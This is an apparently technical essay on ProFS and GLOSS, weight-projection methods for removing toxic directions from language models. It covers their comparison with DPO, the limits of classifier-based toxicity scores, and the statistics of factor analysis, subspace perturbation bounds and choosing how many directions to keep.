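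ProFS beat DPO on three of the four models. DPO did better on Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral that had already been fine-tuned. Neither method achieved much on OPT, where the ProFS reduction of 3 points was only about twice the spread between runs. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by less than a point in every model, though Mistral lost 3 points on one test, WinoGrande, which measures whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

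Uppaal and colleagues also tried the method on broader preferences. They edited Mistral using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset of better and worse chatbot answers in which GPT-4 wrote the better ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the edited model's answers beat the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. On a second dataset, of harmful requests in 19 categories, the win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity.

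These win rates are odd because the edit contains almost no information about which answers people like. Swapping the labels barely affects the subspace, so a dataset that preferred the *worse* answers would have produced nearly the same model. The edit can only stop some layers from writing whatever distinguishes the two kinds of answer. That is fine for toxicity, because good text lacks it. But if the better answers differ by having something extra, such as relevant detail, the edit would remove that. The win rates suggest that this wasn't the main effect in HH-Golden, but nothing in the method prevents it.

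### Is ProFS a "denoised" DPO step?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS does in one calculation what DPO does through noisy training. In a November 2025 blog post, they call it a "denoised, closed-form variant of a single DPO step".

DPO starts from a model π and keeps a frozen copy of it, π₀. For a prompt q with a non-toxic answer y⁻ and a toxic answer y⁺, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁻|q)/π₀(y⁻|q) − log π(y⁺|q)/π₀(y⁺|q) ] ),

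where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the non-toxic answer more likely, relative to the toxic one, than the frozen copy does. (The paper's formula has the two answers the other way round, which would train the model to be toxic, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.) Before the first step the two models are identical, so the square bracket is zero, and the gradient is −β/2 times the average of ∇log π(y⁻|q) − ∇log π(y⁺|q).

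The paper replaces the network with a much simpler model, in which a single matrix W receives an activation x and the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx). Here w_y is the token's output embedding. Differentiating with respect to W gives

∇log π(y|x) = r xᵀ, with r = w_y − w̄,

where w̄ is the average output embedding, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns to the tokens. With one predicted token per text and a learning rate η, the first step therefore changes W by

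ΔW = (ηβ/2N) Σᵢ [ rᵢ⁻(xᵢ⁻)ᵀ − rᵢ⁺(xᵢ⁺)ᵀ ].

Uppaal and colleagues write w_y instead of r because they treat the w̄ terms as cancelling. Those terms cancel only if the two activations are identical, as they are at the first token after a shared prompt, but identical activations can't differ in toxicity. Keeping w̄ corrects the formula without changing its form.

Now substitute the paired factor model, in which xᵢ⁺ contains a toxic component Bfᵢ and both activations contain the context cᵢ. Each pair contributes

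−rᵢ⁺(Bfᵢ)ᵀ + (rᵢ⁻ − rᵢ⁺)cᵢᵀ + terms in μ and noise.

The toxic loadings B do appear, but mixed with other things. The context doesn't cancel as it does in ProFS, because each activation is multiplied by a different r. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that estimating B more cleanly would make it possible to remove it from W more effectively, and that ProFS does this.

The term −r⁺(Bf)ᵀ has B on the wrong side to match the ProFS edit. In the product Wx, the right side of W corresponds to the input and the left side to the output. Because B is on the right, the term changes W's response to toxic inputs. When x has a component along Bf, the step lowers the scores of toxic tokens. The natural edit would then be W(I − P), which removes the toxic part of the input. ProFS instead uses (I − P)W, which removes the toxic part of the output, whatever the input.

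(I − P)W and W(I − P) can be very different operations. Let axis 1 be the toxic direction and let W swap two coordinates. Then (I − P)W maps the toxic input (1, 0) to (0, 1) and maps (0, 1) to zero, while W(I − P) maps (1, 0) to zero and (0, 1) to (1, 0). In a real MLP, W(I − P) isn't defined. GPT-2 medium's output matrix takes in 4,096 neuron values and writes 1,024 coordinates. The toxic directions have 1,024 coordinates, so they can only be removed on the output side.

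The two methods are still linked through r, which is built from token embeddings. The SVD directions in GPT-2 have large dot products with the embeddings of swear words, and DPO's first step pushes the output away from those embeddings when the toxic text contains those words. So we should expect some overlap on the output side.

Uppaal and colleagues measured this overlap by computing DPO's first gradient G for GPT-2's MLP output matrices and taking the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio was well above the value for a random matrix, which would be about 0.04 for two directions out of 1,024. It was higher in later layers and grew with the number of samples.

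But the largest values on the plot are around 0.45, which squares to 0.2, so even there about four-fifths of the gradient, measured by squared size, lies outside the subspace that ProFS removes. The ratio also doesn't reflect the input side of G, or whether the two changes to W have the same sign. It shows that DPO's first step uses a few directions unusually heavily, but it doesn't show that ProFS is a cleaner version of that step.

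DPO scored 37.6% with both 500 and 1,000 pairs and 36.4% with 2,000. More data didn't close the gap with ProFS, which suggests that noise isn't the main thing holding DPO back. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, studied four language models and found that DPO works through small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Some groups of neurons reduce toxicity, while others promote its opposite. ProFS can't promote the opposite of toxicity, because it deletes output in both directions.

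Uppaal and colleagues found some support for the comparison. Both methods make swear words less likely and common words more likely, and in both, the effects of separate layers are nearly additive. I think this evidence supports the claim that the two methods affect word choice similarly. The derivation doesn't show that one is a denoised step of the other.

### One subspace for every layer

ProFS uses the top singular vectors of every layer it edits as toxic directions. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that it shouldn't, because some layers barely express toxicity. They add a signal strength α to the paired model, so that the toxic component of a layer becomes αBf. When α is small, the differences between toxic and non-toxic activations are mostly noise, and the SVD returns directions that fit the noise. They use α to explain why layers differ and don't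 try to estimate it. Data from a single layer can't determine α, since doubling α and halving B leaves αBf unchanged.

The top direction at each layer of a small Qwen3 model was projected onto the vocabulary to see which words it promoted. At layers 21 and 22 it promoted swear words, but at the last layer it promoted "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". In the last two layers of GPT-2, which ProFS edits, the top direction promoted single letters and words such as "the" and "and".

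Their method, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), therefore pools the layers:

1. Take the top singular vectors from every layer as candidates.
2. Score each candidate by the fraction of its highest-scoring tokens that appear in a list of bad words, and keep those well above the average score.
3. Run PCA on the survivors to get a single subspace, and project it out of the MLP output matrices in all the edited layers.

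The resulting subspace has between 5 and 14 dimensions, depending on the model. Using one subspace also fixes a weakness in ProFS, because no edited MLP layer can then write along any of the removed directions. The published scoring rule uses only one end of each direction, so a toxic direction would get a low score if the SVD happened to return it reversed.

The case for a shared subspace is weaker than Duan and colleagues suggest. They added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer to average activations from the first and last layers, and the top tokens became swear words. This is not the strong evidence they claim for toxic directions being shared across layers, because the vocabulary reading is linear, so adding a large enough multiple of a direction that promotes swear words will have this effect on any activation. Comparing the layers' own directions gives better evidence. Some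 were nearly identical in neighbouring layers, while others differed considerably.

The toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Original | ProFS | GLOSS | GLOSS without ranking | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.283 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.248 | 0.473 |
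| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.304 | 0.458 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.413 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.267 | 0.414 |

GLOSS had a lower score than ProFS on every model, by a large margin on three and a small one on the others. On Qwen3-8B, it also raised perplexity less, from 10.6 to 11.4, compared with 12.5 for ProFS. The two methods edited different layers in four of the six models. In the other two, where they edited the same layers, GLOSS was clearly better on Llama and about equal on Gemma.

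The random subspaces had the same number of dimensions as the toxic ones and were orthogonal to them. Removing the random subspaces hardly changed toxicity, so the reduction from removing the toxic ones isn't a side effect of deleting a few arbitrary directions. A stricter control would remove directions that matter for something else, such as informality.

The column without ranking shows how GLOSS performs when it pools the layers but doesn't use the bad-word list. It beats ProFS on Qwen3-8B and GPT-J but does worse on the other four models, so much of the improvement seems to come from choosing directions by their association with bad words rather than from pooling the layers.

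Duan and colleagues also tested the simpler idea that toxicity resides in particular neurons. They ranked the neurons' output vectors by similarity to a toxic direction and switched off the top 500, about 0.5% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium. This reduced the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in the small Qwen3 model. Many of the remaining neurons can also write a little along the toxic directions, some of them when their values are negative. Several vectors that the ranking classed as non-toxic promote swear words once their sign is reversed. Projection works better because it removes the toxic component from every column of W. The small reduction also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

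An earlier version of the work, *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), shows how sensitive the edit is to the starting layer. On Mistral 7B, perplexity was 9.7 when the edit started at layer 3 and 231.7 when it started at layer 2. Some rows in the two versions' tables of top tokens are probably mislabelled, because different models are unlikely to produce identical lists. The seven tokens that the 2025 version prints for OPT's first direction reappear in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B in the 2026 version, and those for Mistral reappear for Gemma-2-9B.

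### Vocabulary or behaviour?

GLOSS picks directions that promote swear words, removes them, and then measures the result with Detoxify. If Detoxify mainly detects swear words, this test is close to circular. ProFS uses no word list, but it also measures the result with Detoxify.

Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that its classifier, Detoxify, gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70%, which falls to 0.05% without the word "stupid". *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, written by members of Unitary for Scientific American, explains that insults and profanity almost always produce a high score, whatever the writer's intent. But Detoxify does respond to more than individual words, since "Women are not as smart as men" scores 91.41% without containing an insult or obscenity.

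Another widely used classifier, Perspective, has a similar weakness. In a test by Surge AI, Perspective gave scores above 0.9 to 61% of the harmless texts containing profanity and 87% of the toxic ones. Surge AI sells data for training such systems, so it has an interest in the matter.

Some of Duan and colleagues' printed samples show the effect on their results. One prompt begins a report in which a woman says that someone "shoved his hand". The original models mostly continue with a sexual assault. After the edit, Qwen3-4B describes the hand going into her chest and pulling out a heart, which Detoxify scores at 0.002. The edited Qwen3-14B describes the man taking her phone, pulling her towards him and trying to kiss her, which lowers the score from 0.986 to 0.172. The explicit words are gone, but the second continuation still describes an assault. The scores also cover only the first 10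 tokens of each continuation, so they are likely to miss hostility that takes a sentence or two to develop.

Using a different classifier can change the conclusion. Beniwal and Singh gave the same outputs to two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard, and found that the share flagged as unsafe differed by 25 to 40 percentage points. When they edited attention layers, safety improved according to LlamaGuard but worsened according to PolyGuard. They think this is because PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers.

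Uppaal and colleagues raised the question of vocabulary themselves and ran two small tests on Mistral. To see whether the edit removes only words, they made harmful requests in polite language. When asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without permission, the original model advised against it and then began listing steps, while the edited model answered only "You can't." When asked how to build a fake banking website to steal colleagues' passwords, both models answered "You can't", but the edited model went on to say that one could try, would probably succeed and would probably get caught. Uppaal and colleagues count the edited model's answer as a refusal, which seems generous.

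To test whether the edit deletes whole topics, they asked the edited model about the origin of a swear word and for an educational piece on why such words can hurt people. It answered both requests and used the words freely, which is decent evidence that the edit doesn't simply erase a vocabulary. Attention layers, which ProFS doesn't change, may still be able to copy the words from the prompt.

The two tests used different edits, however. The model that answered questions about swear words had the toxicity edit, while the one given polite harmful requests had the HH-Golden edit, whose pairs cover a much broader range of harms. Uppaal and colleagues don't report how the toxicity edit handles malicious requests that contain no toxic words.

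## When can shared variation be separated from noise?

ProFS and GLOSS both assume that the top directions of an SVD carry shared variation and the later ones carry noise. Factor analysis doesn't need that assumption because it estimates the noise separately, but it has to estimate both the noise and the shared variation from the same covariance matrix C. Suppose a researcher knows the number of factors k and knows C exactly, without sampling error. Choosing the D noise variances in Ψ then determines the shared part, since LLᵀ = C − Ψ. The split is unique if only one choice of Ψ gives C − Ψ rank k and no negative eigenvalues.

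### Counting equations and unknowns

C is symmetric, so it supplies D(D + 1)/2 equations. The unknowns are Dk loadings and D noise variances, less k(k − 1)/2, because rotating the factors can set that many loadings to zero without changing LLᵀ. There are at least as many equations as unknowns when

(D − k)² ≥ D + k.

The largest k that satisfies this is Ledermann's bound, after a paper of 1937:

| Coordinates D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
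|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most factors k | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 979 | 4,005 |

When the number of factors is above the bound, the split between shared variation and noise is generally not unique, which is why two coordinates could not fix the loadings of even one factor. Bekker and ten Berge proved in 1997 that the split is unique below the bound for almost every choice of loadings (recounted in *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025). Exactly at the bound, the split may not be unique even though there are as many equations as unknowns. For example, six coordinates and three factors give 21 equations in 21 unknowns, but these generally have two solutions.

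### Anderson and Rubin's condition

"Almost every" leaves out special cases, and loading matrices with many zeros are often among them. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin gave a condition one can check for a particular L. The split is unique if, no matter which row is deleted, the remaining rows contain two separate sets of k rows, each with rank k.

The proof is short. Let i be the deleted coordinate, lᵢ its row of L, and A and B the two sets. Covariances between different coordinates contain no noise, so C_AB = L_A L_Bᵀ, C_iB = lᵢL_Bᵀ and C_Ai = L_A lᵢᵀ. Since L_A and L_B are invertible,

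C_iB (C_AB)⁻¹ C_Ai = lᵢlᵢᵀ.

The left side uses only known covariances. The right side is the part of coordinate i's variance that comes from the factors, and the rest is noise. Any other solution with k factors must satisfy the same equations, so it has the same noise variances. With one factor, the formula reduces to c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃, which recovered the first loading in the four-coordinate example.

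The condition requires at least 2k + 1 coordinates for k factors, or 21 for ten factors. It is sufficient but not necessary. Sturma and colleagues discuss a pattern of zeros for which six coordinates almost always determine three factors, although the condition would require seven.

A factor that moves only two coordinates violates the condition. Deleting the row for one of them leaves a single row that involves the factor, and only one of the sets can contain that row. The ambiguity remains however large D is, because C depends only on the product of the two loadings. Every factor must therefore move at least three coordinates. The condition also fails when k is too high, since a surplus factor can load on a single coordinate and absorb any amount of its noise.

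### Noise variances at or below zero

Sometimes the unique solution requires a negative noise variance, which is impossible. For example, three standardised coordinates with c₁₂ = c₁₃ = 0.8 and c₂₃ = 0.5 have a valid correlation matrix, but the first squared loading is 0.64/0.5 = 1.28, so the first noise variance would have to be 1 − 1.28 = −0.28. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. Some pairs of subjects in Spearman's table also gave a squared loading above 1.

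When a fitting routine is constrained to avoid negative noise variances, it will often set a variance that would have been negative to zero. If this happens to the first coordinate in a one-factor model, the estimated factor becomes ẑ = (x₁ − m₁)/l₁, which depends only on that coordinate. A researcher looking for a behaviour spread over many coordinates would then be measuring just one. A surplus factor can also reduce a noise variance to zero. In the four-coordinate example, a second factor with a loading of 2 on the fourth coordinate accounts for all of that coordinate's variance of 4 and leaves no noise.

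Arai (2025) reports in *Identifiability and improper solutions in the probabilistic partial least squares regression* that such solutions also slow the fitting. Arai's remedy is to require every coordinate's scaled loadings to have the same overall size. That would be a strange requirement for activations, because it rules out any coordinate that the factors don't affect, such as the fourth one in the example.

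### Plenty of equations, but which noise?

With 4,096 coordinates and ten factors, there are 8,390,656 equations for 45,011 unknowns, so uniqueness is rarely a problem. But real activations almost certainly don't satisfy all the equations exactly, so the algorithm returns the best approximate solution, which depends on what the researcher assumed about the noise.

The compromise also depends on the coordinates. Multiplying each coordinate by its own constant, with the constants on the diagonal of a matrix S, turns a diagonal Ψ into SΨS, which is still diagonal, but turns the equal noise of probabilistic PCA, σ²I, into σ²S², which is no longer equal. A rotation R leaves σ²I unchanged, since Rσ²IRᵀ = σ²I, but turns Ψ into RΨRᵀ, which is usually not diagonal.

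This is why one factor stopped fitting the four-coordinate example after a 45-degree rotation of x₃ and x₄. The new coordinates, s = (x₃ + x₄)/√2 and d = (x₃ − x₄)/√2, each have a noise variance of 2.25, and their noise covariance is (0.5 − 4)/2 = −1.75.

Two factors do fit. If the second has loadings of about 1.32 on s and −1.32 on d, every noise variance becomes 0.5. This second factor points along the old fourth coordinate, which was pure noise before the change of axes. So two researchers who store the same activations in different axes could disagree about whether there are one or two factors.

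### Does the residual stream have natural axes?

A diagonal noise model is therefore justified only if there is some reason to prefer the axes in which a network happens to store its activations. The architecture gives little reason, since one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that, in an idealised class of networks, one can also stretch the activations unevenly without changing the computation, which would undermine the assumption of equal noise too. Real transformers allow less freedom because they normalise the size of each activation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists two features that can also tie a network to particular axes: normalisation layers that scale each coordinate separately, and a frozen output embedding.

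Training gives more of a reason to expect special axes. Elhage and colleagues linked outlier coordinates to the Adam training algorithm. They tested for special axes using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the axes were arbitrary, the numbers in an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. They found far higher values, but randomly rotating the same activations brought the kurtosis down to almost exactly 3. The effect remained when they changed the normalisation to treat all axes alike.

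Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, then varied the training algorithm. Their GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both adjust their steps coordinate by coordinate, but only about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD model was also the worst at predicting text, so this comparison alone doesn't show that coordinate-by-coordinate steps cause the outliers. Stronger evidence comes from a version of Adam they built that makes its adjustments in rotated axes, which removed the outliers without making the model worse. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports the same contrast between Adam and SGD in a model with 12 million parameters.

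de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the axes carry meaning by matching each coordinate of one language model with the most correlated coordinate of another. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27 in the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they found did considerably better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical". McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual axes of separately trained transformers differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. The two results are compatible if the original axes' advantage is real but slight.

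Even if the axes are natural, the noise may not be independent across them. One could test this by fitting the same factor model to the original activations and to randomly rotated copies, then comparing how well each predicts new activations. If diagonal noise suits the original axes, the model fitted to the original activations should predict clearly better. Shafran and colleagues adopt the diagonal form from the standard model and share a single Ψ across their thousands of local factor models.

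### Allowing correlated noise

Economists met a similar problem because the share prices of two companies in the same industry can move together for reasons unrelated to the wider market. In 1983, Chamberlain and Rothschild dropped the requirement that Ψ be diagonal. Their *approximate factor model* instead requires the k eigenvalues of the signal LLᵀ to grow without limit as the number of coordinates grows, while the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance stays bounded. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to a growing gap between eigenvalues k and k + 1 of C, so the assumption can be stated in terms of C without hidden variables.

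Fan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust high dimensional factor models with applications to statistical machine learning*, make a stronger assumption, which they call pervasiveness, that the signal eigenvalues grow in proportion to D. This happens when each factor influences a fixed share of the coordinates. Under this assumption, PCA and factor analysis give approximately the same answer. Uppaal and colleagues cite this work as background for ProFS, and Yiqiao Zhong is an author of both papers.

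With one factor, the signal eigenvalue λ is the sum of the squared loadings. If ν is the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance, the angle θ between PCA's first direction and the loading vector satisfies

sin θ ≤ ν/λ.

Suppose we enlarge the four-coordinate example while keeping its proportions, so that three-quarters of the D coordinates have a loading of 1 and the rest contain only noise with variance 4. The variance along the signal direction is 0.75D + 0.5. With four coordinates this is 3.5, so PCA wrongly ranks a noise coordinate first. With eight it is 6.5, and PCA correctly ranks the signal direction first. With 4,096 it is 3,072.5, while the noise variance is still at most 4 in any direction. Mixing the coordinates in pairs, as we did with x₃ and x₄, doesn't affect these results, because a rotation doesn't change eigenvalues.

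A factor can explain little of each coordinate's variance and still be easy to find. In a simulation by Fan and colleagues with 400 coordinates, two factors account for only about 2% of each coordinate's variance, but the signal eigenvalues are about 100, compared with 25 for the noise.

*Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series* (2022) points out that the theory fully identifies the factors only as the number of coordinates goes to infinity. A given neural network has a fixed number, so in practice what matters is how large the gap is. The model also separates factors from noise by strength, so any disturbance that moves many coordinates together counts as a factor. This would include differences in topic that remain after subtracting within contrast pairs, like those behind the third and fourth directions in GPT-2.

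### Weak and narrow behaviours

A behaviour that moves only a few coordinates has a signal eigenvalue that doesn't grow with D. In the enlarged example with 4,096 coordinates, a second factor with a loading of 1 on three of the quieter coordinates would have a variance of about 3.5 along its direction. PCA would rank it below the main factor and all 1,024 loud coordinates, in about 1,026th place. A faint behaviour can also rank below the loud coordinates, even if it is widespread. Loadings of 0.02 on every coordinate, with mixed signs, give an eigenvalue of only 4,096 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.6.

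*Eigenvalue tests for the number of latent factors in short panels* (2022) classifies factors by how fast their average squared loading shrinks as the number of coordinates, D, grows. The average stays constant for a strong factor, falls like 1/√D for a weak one, and falls faster than that for a "vanishing" one. A behaviour confined to three coordinates is a vanishing factor because its average falls like 1/D.

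Factor analysis with diagonal noise could still find the three-coordinate behaviour. Anderson and Rubin's condition holds, and under diagonal noise only a factor can explain the extra covariance among the three coordinates. But if noise can be correlated within small groups, the same covariance could be noise. *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning* (Fan, Li and Liao, 2020) excludes such cases by assuming that the signal is not confined to a few coordinates. So the diagonal assumption matters most for narrow or faint behaviours, where PCA can't replace factor analysis. If the assumption is wrong there, researchers can mistake correlated noise for a behaviour.

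Contrast pairs make a weak behaviour easier to find, but they don't remove the need for a gap. Uppaal and colleagues leave the form of the noise open and prove that the error in the estimated toxic subspace is at most a constant times

(largest singular value of the noise) / (smallest singular value of the toxic signal).

They expect this ratio to shrink with more pairs and more coordinates. Extra coordinates help only if they increase the toxic signal faster than the noise. The denominator also depends on the weakest of the k toxic directions, so one weak direction can spoil the guarantee for the whole subspace. In layers that barely express toxicity, such as those Duan and colleagues found at the end of GPT-2, the ratio may be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

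## How much data is needed, and how many factors should be kept?

A researcher with a few hundred contrast pairs has to estimate the covariance matrix C and the number of factors. Both estimates depend on whether the signal along a direction is strong enough to stand out from the noise in a sample of that size.

### How far can noise turn a subspace?

Davis and Kahan answered this for symmetric matrices, such as C, in 1970, and Wedin extended the answer to rectangular ones, such as the difference matrix, in 1972. The most convenient version for covariance matrices comes from Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*. Let λⱼ be the jth largest eigenvalue of C and Ĉ the estimate of C from a sample. The angle θ between the jth eigenvectors of C and Ĉ satisfies

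sin θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

Here ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value, and the denominator is the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For j = 1, only the gap below counts. The 1970 theorem measures the gap partly with eigenvalues from the sample, which are random. Yu and colleagues replaced this gap with the gap in C, which introduced the factor of 2.

The four-coordinate example has eigenvalues of 4, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the signal is the second eigenvector. If the sampling error ‖Ĉ − C‖ is 0.1, the bound for the signal direction is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, or 24 degrees. For the plane that contains the first two eigenvectors, the gap is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, and the subspace version of the theorem gives 0.2√2/3 ≈ 0.09, or about 5 degrees. So a sample can determine a plane accurately without determining the axes inside it, and choosing k so that the cutoff falls between two nearly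 equal eigenvalues is risky.

For the difference matrix, write T = S + E, where S is a signal of rank k and E is noise. Wedin's theorem implies that the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / sₖ,

where sₖ is the smallest non-zero singular value of S. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a bound of this form for the general case, with the gap sₖ − sₖ₊₁ in the denominator. The ProFS guarantee, noise over the weakest toxic signal, is the same result.

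Uppaal and colleagues work out what the guarantee means for one toxic direction and independent noise of variance 1. The largest singular value of such noise is about √N + √D. The signal's singular value is ‖f‖‖b‖, where f lists the toxic factor's value in each pair and b is its loading vector, after removal of the mean direction. The error is then at most a constant times

(√N + √D) / (‖f‖‖b‖).

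They expect ‖f‖ to grow like √N and ‖b‖ like √D. If so, the bound is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√D, which falls as either N or D grows. The assumption about N is mild, since it holds whenever new pairs are about as toxic as the old ones. The assumption about D requires toxicity to be a strong factor, meaning that it moves a fixed share of the coordinates. The improvement with D is also of little practical use, because a researcher can collect more pairs but can't add coordinates to a given model.

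If N grows and D stays fixed, this bound levels off at a multiple of 1/√D, although the true error in the direction keeps falling. The bound levels off because Wedin's theorem gives a single bound for the left and right singular vectors, as *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) points out before deriving a separate bound for each. The right singular vectors are the directions, and their estimates improve as pairs are added. The left singular vectors estimate how toxic each pair is, and extra pairs hardly improve those estimates because every pair has its own noise.

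The bound can also be too loose to use. With 500 pairs and the 1,024 coordinates of GPT-2 medium, unit noise has a largest singular value of about 54.4, so the bound gives no guarantee unless the signal exceeds 108.7. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin's bound can become vacuous for random noise when the gap is small, and derives tighter bounds that also use the strength of the signal.

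### The detection threshold

For independent noise, one can calculate the error instead of bounding it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens to the SVD of a large noise matrix when someone adds a signal of low rank. Their formulas use noise of variance 1/D (for N ≤ D). Rescaled to variance 1, they show that the SVD detects a direction with signal singular value s only if

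s > (ND)^(1/4).

Below this threshold, the top singular value of T is the same as for pure noise, √N + √D, and its singular vector is almost at right angles to the true direction. Above it, the top singular value is √((s² + N)(s² + D))/s, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

cos² θ = (s⁴ − ND) / (s⁴ + Ds²).

For N = 500 and D = 1,024, the threshold is 26.7 and the noise reaches 54.4:

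| Signal singular value s | Signal length per pair | Top singular value of T | cos² θ, SVD | cos² θ, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 54.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 26.7 | 1.2 | 54.4 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 58.7 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 2.7 | 72.6 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 107.6 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The SVD can therefore detect a signal half as large as the noise's top singular value, but it estimates the signal's direction poorly. At a signal of 40, the top singular value is only 8% above the noise's, and the estimated direction is 46 degrees from the true one.

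The second column assumes that every pair contains the same toxic vector, of length ℓ. Then s = ℓ√N, and the threshold becomes

ℓ > (D/N)^(1/4).

With 500 pairs, the toxic vector must be longer than 1.2 for the SVD to find it. With 50 pairs, it must be longer than 2.1, which is 1.8 times as long. The noise in a single difference has a length of about √1,024 = 32, so the SVD can find a signal that is too weak to detect in any one pair. The number of pairs needed is D/ℓ⁴, so a behaviour half as strong needs 16 times as many pairs. All these lengths are in units of the standard deviation of the noise in the differences, which is √2 times that in a single activation if the noise in the two texts is independent.

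The last column of the table gives the result for the difference of means, again assuming that every pair contains the same toxic vector. Its squared cosine is s²/(s² + D), which has no threshold. At a signal of 26.7, where the SVD finds nothing, the difference of means has a squared cosine of 0.41. It does better because it uses the labels, which the SVD does not, but this advantage depends on the labels being right. Swapping a random quarter of them lowers its squared cosine at a signal of 40 from 0.61 to 0.28, while the SVD's stays at 0.49. The difference of means is therefore the better choice when there are few pairs, the behaviour is weak and the labels are reliable, provided that one direction is enough.

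Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS reduces toxicity in GPT-2 with as few as five pairs. By the formula, the toxic vector would need a length of 3.8 for this few pairs to be enough, but the formula is for large matrices and is only a rough guide with five rows. Toxicity is probably a strong signal in their data because a model pushed towards abuse wrote the toxic texts. Five pairs may well be too few for a subtler behaviour, or for layers where toxicity is barely expressed.

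Real activations also violate the assumptions behind these numbers. Pairs written from one template aren't independent, so 500 of them may carry only as much information as far fewer independent pairs. Coordinates with high noise variance raise the top of the noise spectrum and hide signals that would otherwise be detectable. If the noise covariance is known, Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, recommend rescaling the data so that the noise is equal in all directions, running the SVD, and then transforming the directions back. Under their assumptions, the estimated directions are at least as close to the true ones as those from an ordinary SVD. Factor analysis makes much the same correction when it weights coordinates by Ψ⁻¹, but it has to estimate Ψ.

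### Rules for choosing the rank

One common method is the scree plot, which Raymond Cattell proposed in 1966. The researcher plots the singular values from largest to smallest, looks for an elbow where the curve flattens, and keeps the directions before it. This works when a few singular values are far larger than the rest. But the singular values of pure noise also decline. In the example with 500 pairs, they fall smoothly from 54.4 to 9.6, so a signal with a singular value of 58.7 is easy to miss, and two people may well place the elbow differently.

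*Parallel analysis* chooses the number of factors by simulation instead of by eye. It generates many matrices that have no factors but otherwise resemble the data, and keeps the directions whose singular values are larger than nearly all those from the simulations. These matrices are usually made by shuffling the entries within each column of the data. That would be a mistake for the difference matrix in ProFS, because shuffling preserves each column's average, and the average difference may be most of the behavioural signal that the simulated matrices are supposed to lack. Randomly flipping the sign of each entry avoids this problem. But both methods destroy any correlation in the noise, so parallel analysis counts correlated noise as extra factors.

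A third approach chooses the rank that reconstructs the signal most accurately. Each direction kept adds some signal to the reconstruction, but also some noise, because the estimated direction is tilted away from the true one. For a square matrix with n rows and independent noise of variance 1, Gavish and Donoho showed in 2014 that the best cut-off for singular values is 4/√3 ≈ 2.31 times √n. Noise alone produces singular values only up to about 2√n, so the rule drops some detectable directions that would add more noise than signal.

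The same reasoning gives a cut-off of 63.0 for 500 pairs and 1,024 coordinates, which corresponds to a signal of about 47. A direction with a signal of 40 therefore fails the test, even though the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.49. Dropping it makes sense if the goal is to clean up a noisy matrix, but less sense if the goal is to find out whether a second toxic direction exists. Donoho and colleagues note that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting significant factors.

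Their method, ScreeNOT, extends this cut-off to correlated noise whose covariance is unknown. It works as follows:

1. The user supplies a cap K, which must be at least as large as the true rank.
2. The algorithm deletes the K largest singular values, because they may contain signal, and fills the hole by extrapolating from values K + 1 to 2K + 1.
3. It treats the result as the singular values of the noise alone, and calculates from them the cut-off that minimises the squared error of the reconstruction.

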